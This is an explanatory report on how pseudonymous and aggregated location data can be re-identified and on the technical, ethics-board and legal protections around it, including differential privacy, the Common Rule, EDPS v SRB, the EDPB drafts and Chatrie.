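An organisation that only wants to know how busy places are can publish totals, such as the number of phones near each cell tower in each half hour. No row in the table belongs to a single pseudonym such as K7Q2, so an attacker can't search the table for a trace that contains two known places. Canada's public health agency used totals from millions of phones to study movement during the COVID-19 pandemic.

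Xu, Tu and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, showed that an attacker can sometimes turn totals back into traces. Their attack relies on people's habits. Most people stay in one place at night, so if the table shows three phones at a tower at 2:00 and three at 2:30, they are probably the same three. During the day, the attack assumes that people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed:

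next position = current position + (current position − previous position)

It then matches these predictions to the phones in the next row of the table, keeping the total distance between predictions and matches as small as possible. Finally, it joins each person's days by comparing how they divide their time among places:

G = H(both days together) − ½ × [H(day 1) + H(day 2)]

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about where the person is. If two days of records are each split equally between the same home and the same office, H is 1 for each day and 1 for both days together. G is then 0, so the two days probably belong to the same person. If the second day is instead split equally between two other places, H for both days together is 2, and G is 1.

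Xu and colleagues tested this on totals they had computed from real traces from a Chinese city. They recovered 91% of the positions of 15,500 users of a phone app and 73% of those of 100,000 customers of a mobile operator. The two most visited places singled out over 95% of the recovered traces. When the totals covered whole districts instead of the areas around individual antennas, the attack recovered more of the operator's positions (89%), but the two most visited places singled out fewer of the traces (62%).

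These figures probably overstate how well the attack works. The app's users spent 76% of their time at one tower, so an attacker who found only that tower would be right most of the time. Xu and colleagues also filled gaps in the records with positions along a straight line, which favors an attack that relies on people moving in straight lines. In a separate test with 100,000 of the operator's customers, accuracy was only about 50%.

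D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack and tested it on public data. On GPS traces from about 40 people in Beijing, it recovered at most 41% of positions, and an improved version reached 54%. On 197 taxis in Porto, the best result was 32%. They think the original figures are exaggerated but the leak is real. Their data wasn't ideal for the test, since they had to shift the Beijing traces in time to make them overlap, and many taxis work at night.

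The attack also works only if the totals cover the same people throughout. A city's phone counts probably don't, because people arrive, leave and switch off their phones, but the example study's totals would. If the team published totals for 40,000 cells, they would average one volunteer for every eight cells. Many totals would be 1, and each of those would reveal one person's position.

### Finding out whether someone is in the totals

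Membership inference, which can show whether a person's data went into a model, also works on totals. Suppose an attacker knows the target was in a certain cell at three o'clock. If the total for that cell and time is zero, the target isn't in the data. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) trained a program to combine many weaker clues. But the attacker needed real traces from many other people in the same area, which few attackers have.

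In *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement by generating artificial traces from the published totals. They tested their attack on totals for 1,000 people. Given two sets of totals, only one of which included the target, the attack would pick the right one about 99% of the time. In one dataset, it would still be right 84% of the time when the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's visits and the publisher had added a common type of noise. Totals for millions of people should be safer, because each person affects them less.

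Differential privacy limits what such attacks can learn. A method M satisfies it if the following holds for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and for any set of results S:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given record as without it. A publisher can achieve this by adding random noise with an average size of Δ/ε to each total, where Δ is the most that one record can change all the totals combined.

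The amount of noise depends on what counts as a record. Suppose the example study publishes hourly totals and counts each volunteer once an hour.

| What the noise hides | Δ | Average noise per total at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of a volunteer's data | 1 | 1 |
| One day | 24 | 24 |
| All 90 days | 2,160 | 2,160 |

Guan and colleagues' attack still worked well against noise that hid only single visits, as in the first row. They conclude that only noise strong enough to hide a person's whole day or whole trace is effective. A total of 400 volunteers working in a district would still be useful with noise of 24, but noise of 2,160 would be too large for any total to be useful in a study of 5,000 people.

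The team could solve this by publishing fewer numbers. If it divided the city into 50 districts and published only how many volunteers live in each, every volunteer would affect just one total. The average total would be 100 and the average noise 1, yet the noise would protect each volunteer's entire record. Noise therefore works very well when a publisher needs only a few totals, but badly when it wants thousands about the same people.

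### Adding noise to each position

Noise on totals protects people only if they can trust whoever adds up the data. Otherwise, the phone can add noise before it sends anything. Andrés, Bordenabe and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, proposed a way to do this for someone who wants a list of nearby restaurants without revealing exactly where they are. For any two places x and x′, and any set Z of positions that the phone might report:

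K(x)(Z) ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × K(x′)(Z)

K(x)(Z) is the probability that a phone at x reports a position in Z, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two places. The recipient can tell whether the phone is in Paris or London but has difficulty telling which of two neighboring streets it is on. The value of ε depends on the unit of distance, unlike in ordinary differential privacy.

Suppose ε is ln 4 per 200 metres, or about 0.0069 per metre. A reported position is then at most four times as likely to come from one place as from another 200 metres away. For places 400 metres apart the limit is 16 times, and for places a kilometre apart it is 1,024 times. The phone picks a random direction and a random distance r, with probability density ε² × r × e^(−εr). The average distance is:

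2 ÷ ε = 400 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 289 metres

About 40% of reported positions are within 200 metres of the true position, and 14% are more than 500 metres away. This matters little for a single search, since the phone can request restaurants in a larger area and discard those that are too far away. Andrés and colleagues found the extra data negligible in most cases.

A trace contains many reports from the same home, and an attacker can average them. If the phone draws new noise each time, the errors largely cancel out, and for a large number of reports n the average error is about:

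313 ÷ √n metres

With 100 reports, the remaining error from the noise is 31 metres. The example study produces 96 reports in one night, so by the first morning an attacker could narrow the home down to a few houses. After 90 nights, the error would be about three metres.

Andrés and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They show that the guarantee weakens from ε to nε over n reports, and say that adding separate noise to each position is useful only for a small number of positions. The phone could instead choose one noisy position for the home and report it every night. Averaging the reports would then reveal nothing more about where the home is, but the repeated position would still link the volunteer's records from different days.

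### Reporting a random cell

Randomised response ignores distance. The phone either reports its true cell or picks any other cell on the map at random. With k cells, the probability that it reports the true one is:

p = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1)

The YJMob100K grid has 40,000 cells (200 × 200). If the example study used this grid, each volunteer would send 8,640 overnight reports from home.

| ε | Chance of reporting the true cell | Expected reports of the home cell in 90 nights |
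|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.018% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1% | 86 |
| 10 | 36% | about 3,070 |

The most frequently reported wrong cell would appear about four times by chance, so the home is hidden at ε = 1 or 2 but obvious at ε = 6, even though 99% of the reports are false.

The server can still estimate totals by subtracting the expected number of false reports. But if 100,000 people each sent one report at ε = 1, the estimate for a typical cell would be wrong by about 37,000 people. If a trusted server collected the true cells and added noise to the totals, the estimate would typically be wrong by only one or two people. The estimates therefore lose nearly all their accuracy at this setting if people don't have to trust the server.

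### The noise tests on YJMob100K

Mishra and colleagues tried both methods on YJMob100K. The random noise that had failed to hide Nagoya was geo-indistinguishability with a one-kilometre radius. Its failure isn't surprising, because they compared blocks 20 kilometres wide, and noise of about a kilometre rarely moves anyone into a different block. Recognising the city also does little harm by itself. The more important result is that stronger noise made people's homes only somewhat harder to locate accurately, perhaps because the errors partly cancel out over many nights.

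With randomised response at ε = 2 or less, homes and workplaces became much harder to find, but the estimated map of where people were was badly wrong. At ε = 6 or more, the map was mostly accurate, but the attack found homes and workplaces nearly as often as without protection. Mishra and colleagues found no setting that protected homes and workplaces while keeping the map accurate.

Shuffling the map cells separately for each user made homes and workplaces much harder to locate, but it also left the data almost useless for analysis. Nagoya still had the highest correlation of the ten cities, at 0.4. This is weak evidence that the city remained recognisable, because the highest of ten correlations across 25 blocks could reach that size by chance.

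Mishra and colleagues conclude that current methods can't protect detailed traces without making them much less useful. Their tests support this for methods that change each position separately, but not for every method. They didn't test having a trusted server add noise to totals, which could work well for someone who only needs to know how busy places are.

They also left out PrivTrace because of its computing time. This 2023 method learns movement patterns from whole traces and generates artificial ones with differential privacy. Part of its computing time grows with the cube of the number of map cells. Cells one kilometre wide would reduce that part by a factor of 64, so the method might be practical for a study that can accept a coarser map.

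The tests also did not cover other kinds of synthetic data. Newer generators such as *diffGHOST* may offer a better compromise, if they withstand attacks.

### What the example study could adopt

The team in the example study wants to predict where people go next, and it can do much of that with rounded data. Each phone could convert its positions to 500-metre cells, with larger cells in rural areas, and each night upload one cell for each half hour of the day. A volunteer's file would then have 4,320 rows and no exact positions from which a stranger could work out an address. This is close to the format of YJMob100K, which researchers already use to compare prediction models. The team would no longer be able to detect short trips or tell neighbouring buildings apart.

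Each volunteer's phone could also replace the cell around their home with the word "home". The model could still learn that K7Q2 usually goes home after the gym. Nearby cells would reveal the neighbourhood, but a stranger would have far more households to check.

Adding new noise to every position would be a poor choice because it would make short trips harder to learn, and an attacker could average most of it away at the places where volunteers sleep and work. The team should add noise only to published results, such as the number of volunteers living in each district. Outside researchers could run their programs on the team's server instead of receiving a copy of the traces.

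Once the model works, the team could keep the rounded traces for a fixed period, perhaps a year, so others can check the results, and then delete them. Training the model on the phones would avoid a central file but make errors harder for the team to investigate.

These changes would protect a volunteer much better from a stranger who steals the file than from a flatmate who remembers two places the volunteer has been. The team therefore has to restrict access to the rounded traces as strictly as access to the exact ones.

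## What can an ethics board check, and what does it miss?

The team in the example study could round participants' positions, delete them early or keep them on the phones, but nothing described so far requires it to. An ethics board can make such protections a condition of the study.

### What a board decides

American boards work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). A board has at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main interests lie outside science, and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can invite outside experts, for example in re-identification, but they can't vote.

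To approve a study, the board must find that the team has minimised the risks to volunteers, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. The team must also select volunteers fairly and seek their informed consent. Where appropriate, the plan must include adequate provisions for privacy and confidentiality. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it, and no official at the institution can overrule a rejection. The board can also suspend a study if the team ignores its requirements.

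Once the study is running, the team has to report any planned change and wait for approval, unless volunteers are in immediate danger. In the example study, the team would need approval before switching from nightly uploads to live ones.

An ethics board can check whether a study should take place and whether people can refuse to take part. Technical measures can do neither, because encryption works just as well for a study that should never have started, and replacing names with codes doesn't give anyone a chance to refuse.

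Ethical concerns can also change a study's design. Thees and colleagues tested their AI agents on artificial traces instead of real ones. *Ethical considerations in the use of GPS-based movement tracking in health research* describes a study of how people in rural west India seek medical care. The researchers worried about how much a person's movements reveal and about volunteers feeling watched, so they limited the movement data to visits to health facilities.

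### What a board could ask the example study

*A Geoprivacy by Design Guideline for Research Campaigns* (Kounadi and Resch, 2018) sets out steps for studies in which volunteers carry sensors. An ethics board could turn several of these steps into questions.

| Question | The study's plan | What the board could require |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the key table? | A few members of the team | A privacy manager who doesn't work on the model keeps it |
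| Why record every five minutes? | To capture short trips | A small trial of half-hourly recording |
| When does the team delete the data? | No date yet | Deletion from the phone after each upload, and dates for the traces, backups and key table |
| Who may receive the traces? | Not decided | Written criteria, and an agreement that bans re-identification |
| What about people who never joined? | The app records only positions | New approval before the app records sound or nearby devices |

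Kounadi and Resch also want the team to explain location privacy to volunteers in plain language, give examples, and disclose any remaining risks. For the example study, that would mean stating in the consent form that a stranger who obtained the file could probably work out where a volunteer lives, even without a name.

The board should also ask about maps. In one test that Kounadi and Resch describe, a researcher recovered 79% of the addresses from a high-resolution map of points and 26% from a low-resolution one. Reviews of papers published between 1994 and 2015 repeatedly found maps that showed participants' original locations.

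Some of the guideline's advice suits short studies with borrowed devices better than a 90-day phone study. For example, it recommends that participants keep Bluetooth and Wi-Fi off, or regularly swap devices so that nobody with a scanner can follow one person, but few of the 5,000 volunteers would agree to swap phones.

### Do boards know enough to judge the risk?

The reporter Gary Evans describes a 2017 study of 59 American ethics boards in which 93% of respondents said that online data raises ethical issues, but only 55% thought their board was well versed in the technical side of collecting it. The second figure reflects respondents' opinions of their own boards, and the question wasn't about sensors, which may be even less familiar to them.

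Kounadi and Resch relay a similar worry that a board may approve the consent form and the plan for publishing results without anyone checking the security of the devices and servers. They suggest that a specialised disclosure review board, with members from several disciplines, could advise the ethics board.

Board members interviewed for *It's the Wild, Wild West* (2020) also found it difficult to pinpoint the direct harms that digital research data could cause, and the data didn't fit neatly into their procedures. The level of review depends partly on whether a study poses only minimal risk, which means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. If it does, and the type of study is on an official list, a single experienced reviewer can approve it. A board can easily compare the risk of a blood test with that of daily life, but this is much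 harder for a file that might, in five years' time, reveal a clinic visit.

MRCT Center's *Bioethics Collaborative Executive Summary* (2019) suggests that boards may be overestimating the danger, because there is little evidence of actual harm and people accept the risks of mobile technology every day. Well-documented cases of harm to study volunteers are hard to find, but someone whose employer or ex-partner learns something from a leaked trace may never discover the source. The risk also varies greatly between volunteers. A leak would be unpleasant for most of them but could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent ex-partner. A board could require the team to warn such people before they join.

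Fuller, Shareck and Stanley (2017) argue in *Ethical implications of location and accelerometer measurement in health research studies* that consent should be ongoing, so that participants know how precise and extensive the data is. The example study could show volunteers a map of their first week and ask whether they want to continue. Fuller and colleagues also point out that participants may not think removing names protects them enough.

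These safeguards leave open what researchers owe participants when they come across a risk unrelated to the study. If a phone hasn't moved for three days, for example, the team may have to decide whether to open the key table and call the volunteer. With nightly uploads, the team might notice only if someone was checking the data, and a board could decide in advance whether someone should do so.

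Bystanders are a harder case. PRIM&R's *Research Participants in the Digital Age* describes a study in which participants wore three accelerometers, a GPS device and an outward-facing camera, and the board was mainly concerned about privacy. According to Relias Media's *Mobile Technology, Wearables Are Changing Research, Challenging IRBs*, boards find it especially troubling to determine whether a study might accidentally capture data without consent. Under the Common Rule, a volunteer's partner could count as a research subject if a phone recorded the partner's voice at home and the researchers could readily tell whose it was. The board would then have to require the partner's consent or find grounds to waive it, so it may be simpler to leave the microphone off.

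### When a code takes a project out of review

The Common Rule covers research on "human subjects". A living person is a human subject if researchers obtain information through contact with the person and use it, or if they obtain or use identifiable private information. Information is identifiable if the researchers know whose it is or can readily find out.

The team in the example study has contact with its volunteers, so using coded identifiers doesn't remove the study from review. The US health department, HHS, stated in 2018 guidance that such a study involves human subjects even if the team strips out every identifier before the analysis, although an exemption might still apply.

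The position changes when someone else reuses the data. Suppose a second university receives the main file without the key table and never contacts the volunteers. HHS doesn't count research that uses only coded data as human subjects research if the researchers can't readily identify anyone. Its example is an agreement that the researchers will never receive the key while the volunteers are alive, and no board has to approve that agreement.

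Research on identifiable information can still be exempt if it reuses existing data. One exemption requires researchers to record the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, directly or through linked identifiers, and not to contact or re-identify them. According to WCG IRB (2021), a commercial ethics board, most research on de-identified data is exempt, though the criteria are narrow. Another exemption covers identifiable information that is publicly available. American researchers may therefore be able to study traces that a team has put on the open web without full review, even if the people in them are identifiable.

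Under the HHS guidance, withholding the key isn't enough if the researchers can "readily" identify people by some other means, so an ethics board's decision depends mostly on what counts as "readily". Krumm found such identification hard in 2007, but AI agents can now do it cheaply for many people. The UW–Madison IRB lists address, zip code and employer among the details that may make a dataset identifiable, and an exact trace can reveal all three.

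*Investigating the Magnitude and Persistence of COVID-19–Related Impacts on Affect*, a smartphone study that two university boards approved, classed raw GPS data as inherently identifying. The team kept this data under a separate code, which only the investigators could match to the participants' other data, and analysed summaries such as the distance travelled each day.

The guidance is also looser about hashed identifiers than the US health privacy rule. A code derived from personal details, such as a hashed phone number, fails a condition that rule sets for de-identified data, but it can pass under the Common Rule if the researchers can't readily work out whose it is. That would be hard to argue for a fast hash without a secret key, because it is easy to reverse.

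If researchers unexpectedly learn who someone is, the project becomes human-subjects research and needs review unless it is exempt. HHS recommends, but does not require, that institutions not let researchers decide for themselves whether a project with coded data falls under the rules.

### The decision on YJMob100K

New York University's board had to apply this definition to YJMob100K, the dataset of 100,000 people in Japan. According to Yabe and colleagues, the board decided that the data didn't involve human subjects because the release hid the actual dates and coordinates. The dataset's paper came out in April 2024. By July, Pintér had identified the city, and Mishra and colleagues later recovered the dates.

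Neither attack named anyone, so the board's conclusion may still be defensible, but its reason no longer holds. That reason also fit the rule poorly, because the rule depends on what the researchers themselves can find out. At least some of the authors must have known the city, since they compared the traces with its census. There had also been warnings from earlier releases that failed to protect people, and Pintér's list of them includes Netflix ratings, New York taxi records and public transport tickets in Riga.

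The data went through a different kind of review, in which an advisory board of outside experts supervised the consent process and the handling of the data. Yahoo Japan asked users of its location apps to sign a separate consent form explaining how often and how accurately the apps recorded their location. External researchers could analyse only aggregated data, and the raw data stayed on the company's servers. A university board might well have asked for the same safeguards.

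A company can often choose whether to have an ethics board and how much power to give it. The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. A company that uses its own money to train a movement model on its users' location data may therefore not need an ethics board, although other laws, including data protection law, can still apply.

### What happens after approval

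For studies that go before the full board, the Common Rule requires another review at least once a year. These reviews normally stop once only data analysis remains, even if the data is identifiable. In the example study, collection ends after 90 days, long before the first annual review. The team could then keep exact traces for ten years, as Breda's university may, without the board looking at them again.

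Attacks can improve a lot in that time. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, with help from experts in re-identification, but that is slow compared with the three months it took Pintér to find Nagoya. A board can do better by setting its own conditions at the start, such as a fixed deletion date or a new re-identification test before any release.

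Under the Common Rule, the board should also not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. It should consider the risk to a volunteer if the finished model memorised K7Q2's trace, but police later using the same methods to predict where protesters will gather would probably fall outside its remit. This is a large gap for AI research, because a model trained on data from 5,000 volunteers may affect many more people who never took part.

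### How often researchers report a review

*Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research* (Tonetto, Mohan and colleagues, 2024) examined 118 papers on human movement from 1998 to 2022, which used 149 datasets. Every paper stated that the user identifiers were anonymised, and in some, this was the only mention of privacy.

| What the papers reported | Datasets | Share of 149 |
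|---|---|---|
| Approval by an ethics board | 24 | 16.1% |
| Participants' consent to the study | 19 | 12.8% |
| Privacy steps beyond replacing identifiers once | 10 | 6.7% |
| Identifiers that changed periodically | 9 | 6.0% |

Only one paper gave a protocol number that would let an outsider verify the approval.

A study with no ethics statement may still have been reviewed by a board, since most of the journals and conferences didn't require a statement. Researchers also got three-quarters of the datasets from companies and other holders, and may not have needed approval to use them. But they collected 37 datasets specifically for their studies. At least 13 of these came with no mention of a board, even if all 24 reported approvals were for this group.

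People's exact or approximate home locations were available in 126 of the datasets in the review, but the researchers used them in only 47. A board that asked why the researchers needed home locations might have kept them out of the other 79.

Tonetto and colleagues propose that conferences require a copy of the board's approval, as some already do, and set up committees to check for approval, consent and an ethics statement. The committees' check would be voluntary and wouldn't affect paper acceptance, so the researchers with the most to hide could skip it.

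## When does the law treat pseudonymous location data as personal?

Many projects never go before an ethics board, but in the EU almost anyone who handles personal data has to follow data protection law. If pseudonymous location traces don't count as personal data, that law doesn't apply to them. American law has no single test like this, and its rules depend on factors such as who wants the data, how precise it is and whether anyone is selling it.

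### The European test

The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. It lists location data, names and identification numbers among the things that can identify someone.

Under the GDPR, pseudonymisation means processing data so that nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information. The organisation must keep that information separately and take technical and organisational measures to prevent anyone from making the link. The example study meets this definition as long as its key table stays on a separate machine that few people can access, but it would not if the team kept the table in the same folder as the traces.

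Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Courts and authorities consider the cost, time and available technology. They can disregard a method if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because the law prohibits the method or it would take disproportionate effort.

According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so it doesn't require a name. For example, an advertising company that follows people across websites under pseudonyms and chooses which adverts each one sees is identifying them, even though it doesn't know who they are. By the same reasoning, a data broker's file of positions with advertising identifiers contains personal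 data even before anyone has looked up an address.

### The bank comments in EDPS v SRB

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether coded data is always personal as long as someone has the key. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025), a case about a failed Spanish bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged the sale of Banco Popular in 2017. It later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated, and 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments. Each comment got a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments couldn't see who had written them, and only the SRB could link the codes to people's identity documents.

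In June 2019, the SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with the codes but without the key. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled his decision in 2023, partly because he hadn't examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

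The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the same comments could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte. They were personal for the SRB because it had the key. They might not be personal for Deloitte, but only if it could not undo the pseudonymisation while it controlled the comments and could not identify the people who wrote them in any other way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information.

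The SRB still lost the argument about Deloitte. When an organisation collects people's data, it has to tell them who will receive it. The comments were personal data for the SRB at that point, so it made no difference whether they were still personal data once Deloitte had them. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

The court applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, not the GDPR. But *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that both define personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way, so the ruling also matters for private companies.

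### Why a trace is harder to protect than a comment

The second condition is much harder to meet for a location trace than for a comment about a bank's valuation. The comment may contain few clues about its author, but the trace shows where the person sleeps.

If a second university received the main file of the example study without the key table, it could probably use AI agents like those in the Swiss test to identify some of the volunteers, for about two dollars an attempt. That effort would be hard to call disproportionate, so the file is very likely personal data for the second university too.

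Under the ruling, data that isn't personal for a recipient becomes personal if the recipient passes it to an organisation that may reasonably be able to identify people. It is then personal for both the transfer and everything the next organisation does with it. A team therefore can't avoid the GDPR by sending traces through a partner that can't identify anyone.

The EDPB assesses data held by a contractor from the perspective of the organization the contractor works for. If a company stores traces on a university's behalf, the data is therefore personal for the company even if it never sees the key.

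### The EDPB's two drafts

The EDPB published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, eight months before the ruling. Under the draft, coded data was personal if anyone could reasonably combine it with the identifying information, even when separate organisations held the two parts. If the key was destroyed, the data still had to pass the general test for anonymity. This matters for location data because the example study's team could delete its key table and still have a file that shows where 5,000 people live.

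The 2026 draft on anonymisation takes account of the ruling. The EDPB accepted comments on it from July until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ. The draft proposes three tests and would treat data that passes all of them as anonymous.

| Test | What the data must not contain or allow | The example study's main file |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | A unique combination of details about one person | Fails, because a few positions single out almost anyone |
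| No Linkage | Matching a record with other data about the same person | Fails, because phone companies and apps record the same movements |
| No Inference | Learning something specific about a person that depends on their data and could affect them | Fails, because it reveals homes and workplaces |

In an example from the guidelines that is much like this study, an organisation removes all direct identifiers from an app's precise location data and sorts the positions into 24-hour tracks. On weekdays, one user is always in the same residential building at night and in the same commercial building from nine to five. Anyone with the tracks can infer the user's home and work addresses, which the EDPB considers specific and meaningful.

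Data that fails a test isn't automatically personal, so the organisation has to check whether the failure lets anyone identify a person. *Anonymisation After SRB*, on the blog digidata, welcomes this approach because a record can be unique without revealing whose it is. Critics of the early unicity studies made the same point. The point is weaker for precise traces, because the unique record usually contains an address.

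Several details of the draft make it harder to call traces anonymous. An organisation may need to consider whether partners, colleagues, neighbours, investigative journalists or criminals could identify someone, depending on who could get the data. It shouldn't assume that nobody would be interested enough to try. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protection, but it doesn't count as a legal prohibition. If one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal unless the organisation handles that person's data separately.

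The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster. But it doesn't consider an attack effective if the attacker can't tell which results are correct. In its example, an attack on a file of salaries gets one employee's salary right, but the attacker doesn't know which employee's. It would be hard to dismiss the Swiss agents on these grounds, since 18 of the 19 names they gave were correct.

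Some location data could still count as non-personal. If the team gave outside researchers access to rounded traces on a secure server, and none of them knew any of the volunteers or who took part, it could argue that these researchers can't identify anyone. If it published the same traces on the web, it would also have to consider the volunteers' colleagues and ex-partners, who might need to know only two places a volunteer had been to find that person's trace.

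### Should it depend on who holds the data?

In court, the EDPS argued that coded data is personal for everyone as long as the identifying information exists. The EDPB supported this view, warning that organisations could otherwise share coded data, publish it or send it abroad without restriction, even if this put people at risk. The SRB and the European Commission argued that whether the data is personal depends on what each holder can do to identify people.

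The court rejected the stricter view, partly because an organisation can't carry out certain duties, such as informing people, if it has no way of knowing who they are. It thought the rule on passing data to others addressed much of the EDPB's concern.

The stricter view is simpler to apply, and it still protects people if a recipient later buys a second dataset that reveals who they are. But it gives recipients the same duties however well the data is protected, which weakens their incentive to ask for less revealing data.

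Both views usually lead to the same result for exact traces. They differ for a file that contains, for example, only the distance each volunteer travelled per day. Under the stricter view, the file is personal data for anyone who receives it while the key table exists. Under the court's view, it may be anonymous for a recipient who has no similar records to compare it with.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing the recipient-based view into the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, and wouldn't become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could. The second part appears to go further than the ruling, under which such a transfer can make the data personal for the sender too. In February 2026,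 the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers not to change the definition of personal data.

Lawmakers had not settled the matter by July 2026. In *Context Is Not a Loophole*, digidata argued that the EDPB had now accepted a context-based approach but had left too much practical uncertainty for the Omnibus to resolve. The definition will change only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments both agree.

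### From 19 codes to three names

*Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a credit union robbery in Virginia, shows how the US Fourth Amendment applies to location records without names.

Google had worked with law enforcement to develop a three-stage process for geofence warrants. It first gave police the positions of 19 users near the credit union, without their names. Police then chose nine of them, and Google provided two hours of their positions, including some outside the original search area. Finally, police chose three of the nine and received identifying details such as names and phone numbers. One was Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential neighbourhood straight afterwards.

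The codes kept police from learning the names of the other 16 users from Google, but the Supreme Court opinions show that this depended largely on the company. According to Justice Jackson's concurrence, police initially asked for further location data and account details for all 19 users, and the warrant did not prevent this. They shortened the list because Google insisted. Three of the nine longer traces led to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital, so the unnamed records could already have helped police work out who some of these people were.

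In the Court's account, the government relied on two arguments, neither of which was that records without names reveal nothing about anyone. It argued that obtaining only two hours of data doesn't count as a search, because a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why someone went. It also invoked the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie had voluntarily given his movements to Google because Location History was optional.

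The Court ruled 6–3 against the government in June 2026. Writing for five justices, Justice Kagan held that people can reasonably expect their phone's location records to stay private, even if police want records from only a short period. A brief visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be very revealing. The government had conceded that following someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but it said that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan replied that whether something is a search can't depend on what police happen to find.

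She also rejected the idea that users had truly shared their movements. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't work correctly without it. The prompt didn't explain how often or how precisely Google would record them.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. He considered the records Chatrie's property, a diary that Google stored for him, and he found a search at the first and second stages, before police had any names. The majority didn't discuss whether using codes instead of names makes a difference. But it described all three stages as parts of the search process, which suggests that removing names doesn't take location records outside the Fourth Amendment.

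Three justices dissented. Alito and Barrett thought that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the data, as a customer gives information to a bank. Alito, joined on this point by Thomas, also argued that the Court shouldn't have taken the case. He thought the ruling wouldn't affect Chatrie, and that it wouldn't affect future warrants of this kind, because Google had moved the records onto phones.

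The Court left the appeals court to decide whether, at each stage, the warrant was specific enough and police had good enough grounds. Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third stages unlawful. Chatrie may still gain nothing, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a faulty warrant. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts this outcome. It also notes that many other apps collect location data, and that police will now normally need a valid warrant to get that data.

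How far this protects a research study is unclear. A good consent form explains how often and how precisely the app records location, so the government could argue that the volunteers knowingly shared their movements. The scooter riders in Los Angeles lost their case on a similar argument. But 90 days of positions reveal far more than the two hours in *Chatrie*, and volunteers agreed to help researchers, not the police. The ruling also doesn't settle whether police need a warrant when they buy location data from a broker.

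### Limits on selling location data

The United States has no general federal law on commercial location data. The FTC has instead used its power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2024, it announced cases against two data brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, and finalized the orders against both the following month.

Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. The FTC alleged that the company kept using data after learning that people hadn't given informed consent, and that it sold inferences about their health, politics and religion. Mobilewalla collected much of its data from the automated auctions that decide which advert a phone will show. According to the FTC, it gathered more than 500 million advertising identifiers with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020.

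With limited exceptions, the orders bar both companies from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, places of worship and shelters. Mobilewalla also may not sell data that reveals someone's home, or collect data from advertising auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them. Using advertising identifiers, which are codes, didn't protect either company from FTC action. The orders bind only these two companies, but other brokers can see from them what the FTC considers unlawful.

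Privacy laws in Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia depend more on precision, treating a location as sensitive if it places someone within 1,750 feet (about 533 metres). Companies generally need consent to process such data, but Maryland instead allows processing only when it is strictly necessary for a product or service the person has asked for. Some states, including Maryland and Oregon, also ban selling precise locations, even with the person's consent. Oregon's ban took effect in January 2026.

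Data with a code in place of a name is usually still covered by these laws, because it counts as personal if a company can reasonably link it to a person. But using a code can reduce a company's duties. Virginia, for example, lets a company refuse requests to see or delete pseudonymous data if it keeps the identifying information separate and under effective controls. Virginia's law also exempts universities, so it would affect a company that ran the example study more than a university that did.

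### The rule on sending bulk data abroad

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The rule also covers many companies and people connected with those countries.

For location data, the rule applies to more than 1,000 US devices and to positions precise to within 1,000 metres, even if the data is anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified or encrypted. On this point it is much stricter than European law, which does not cover anonymous data. It also has a different purpose, which is to guard against foreign intelligence services. Such a service may have other data that identifies the people, and it can learn about a military base from the movements of phones without knowing whose they are.

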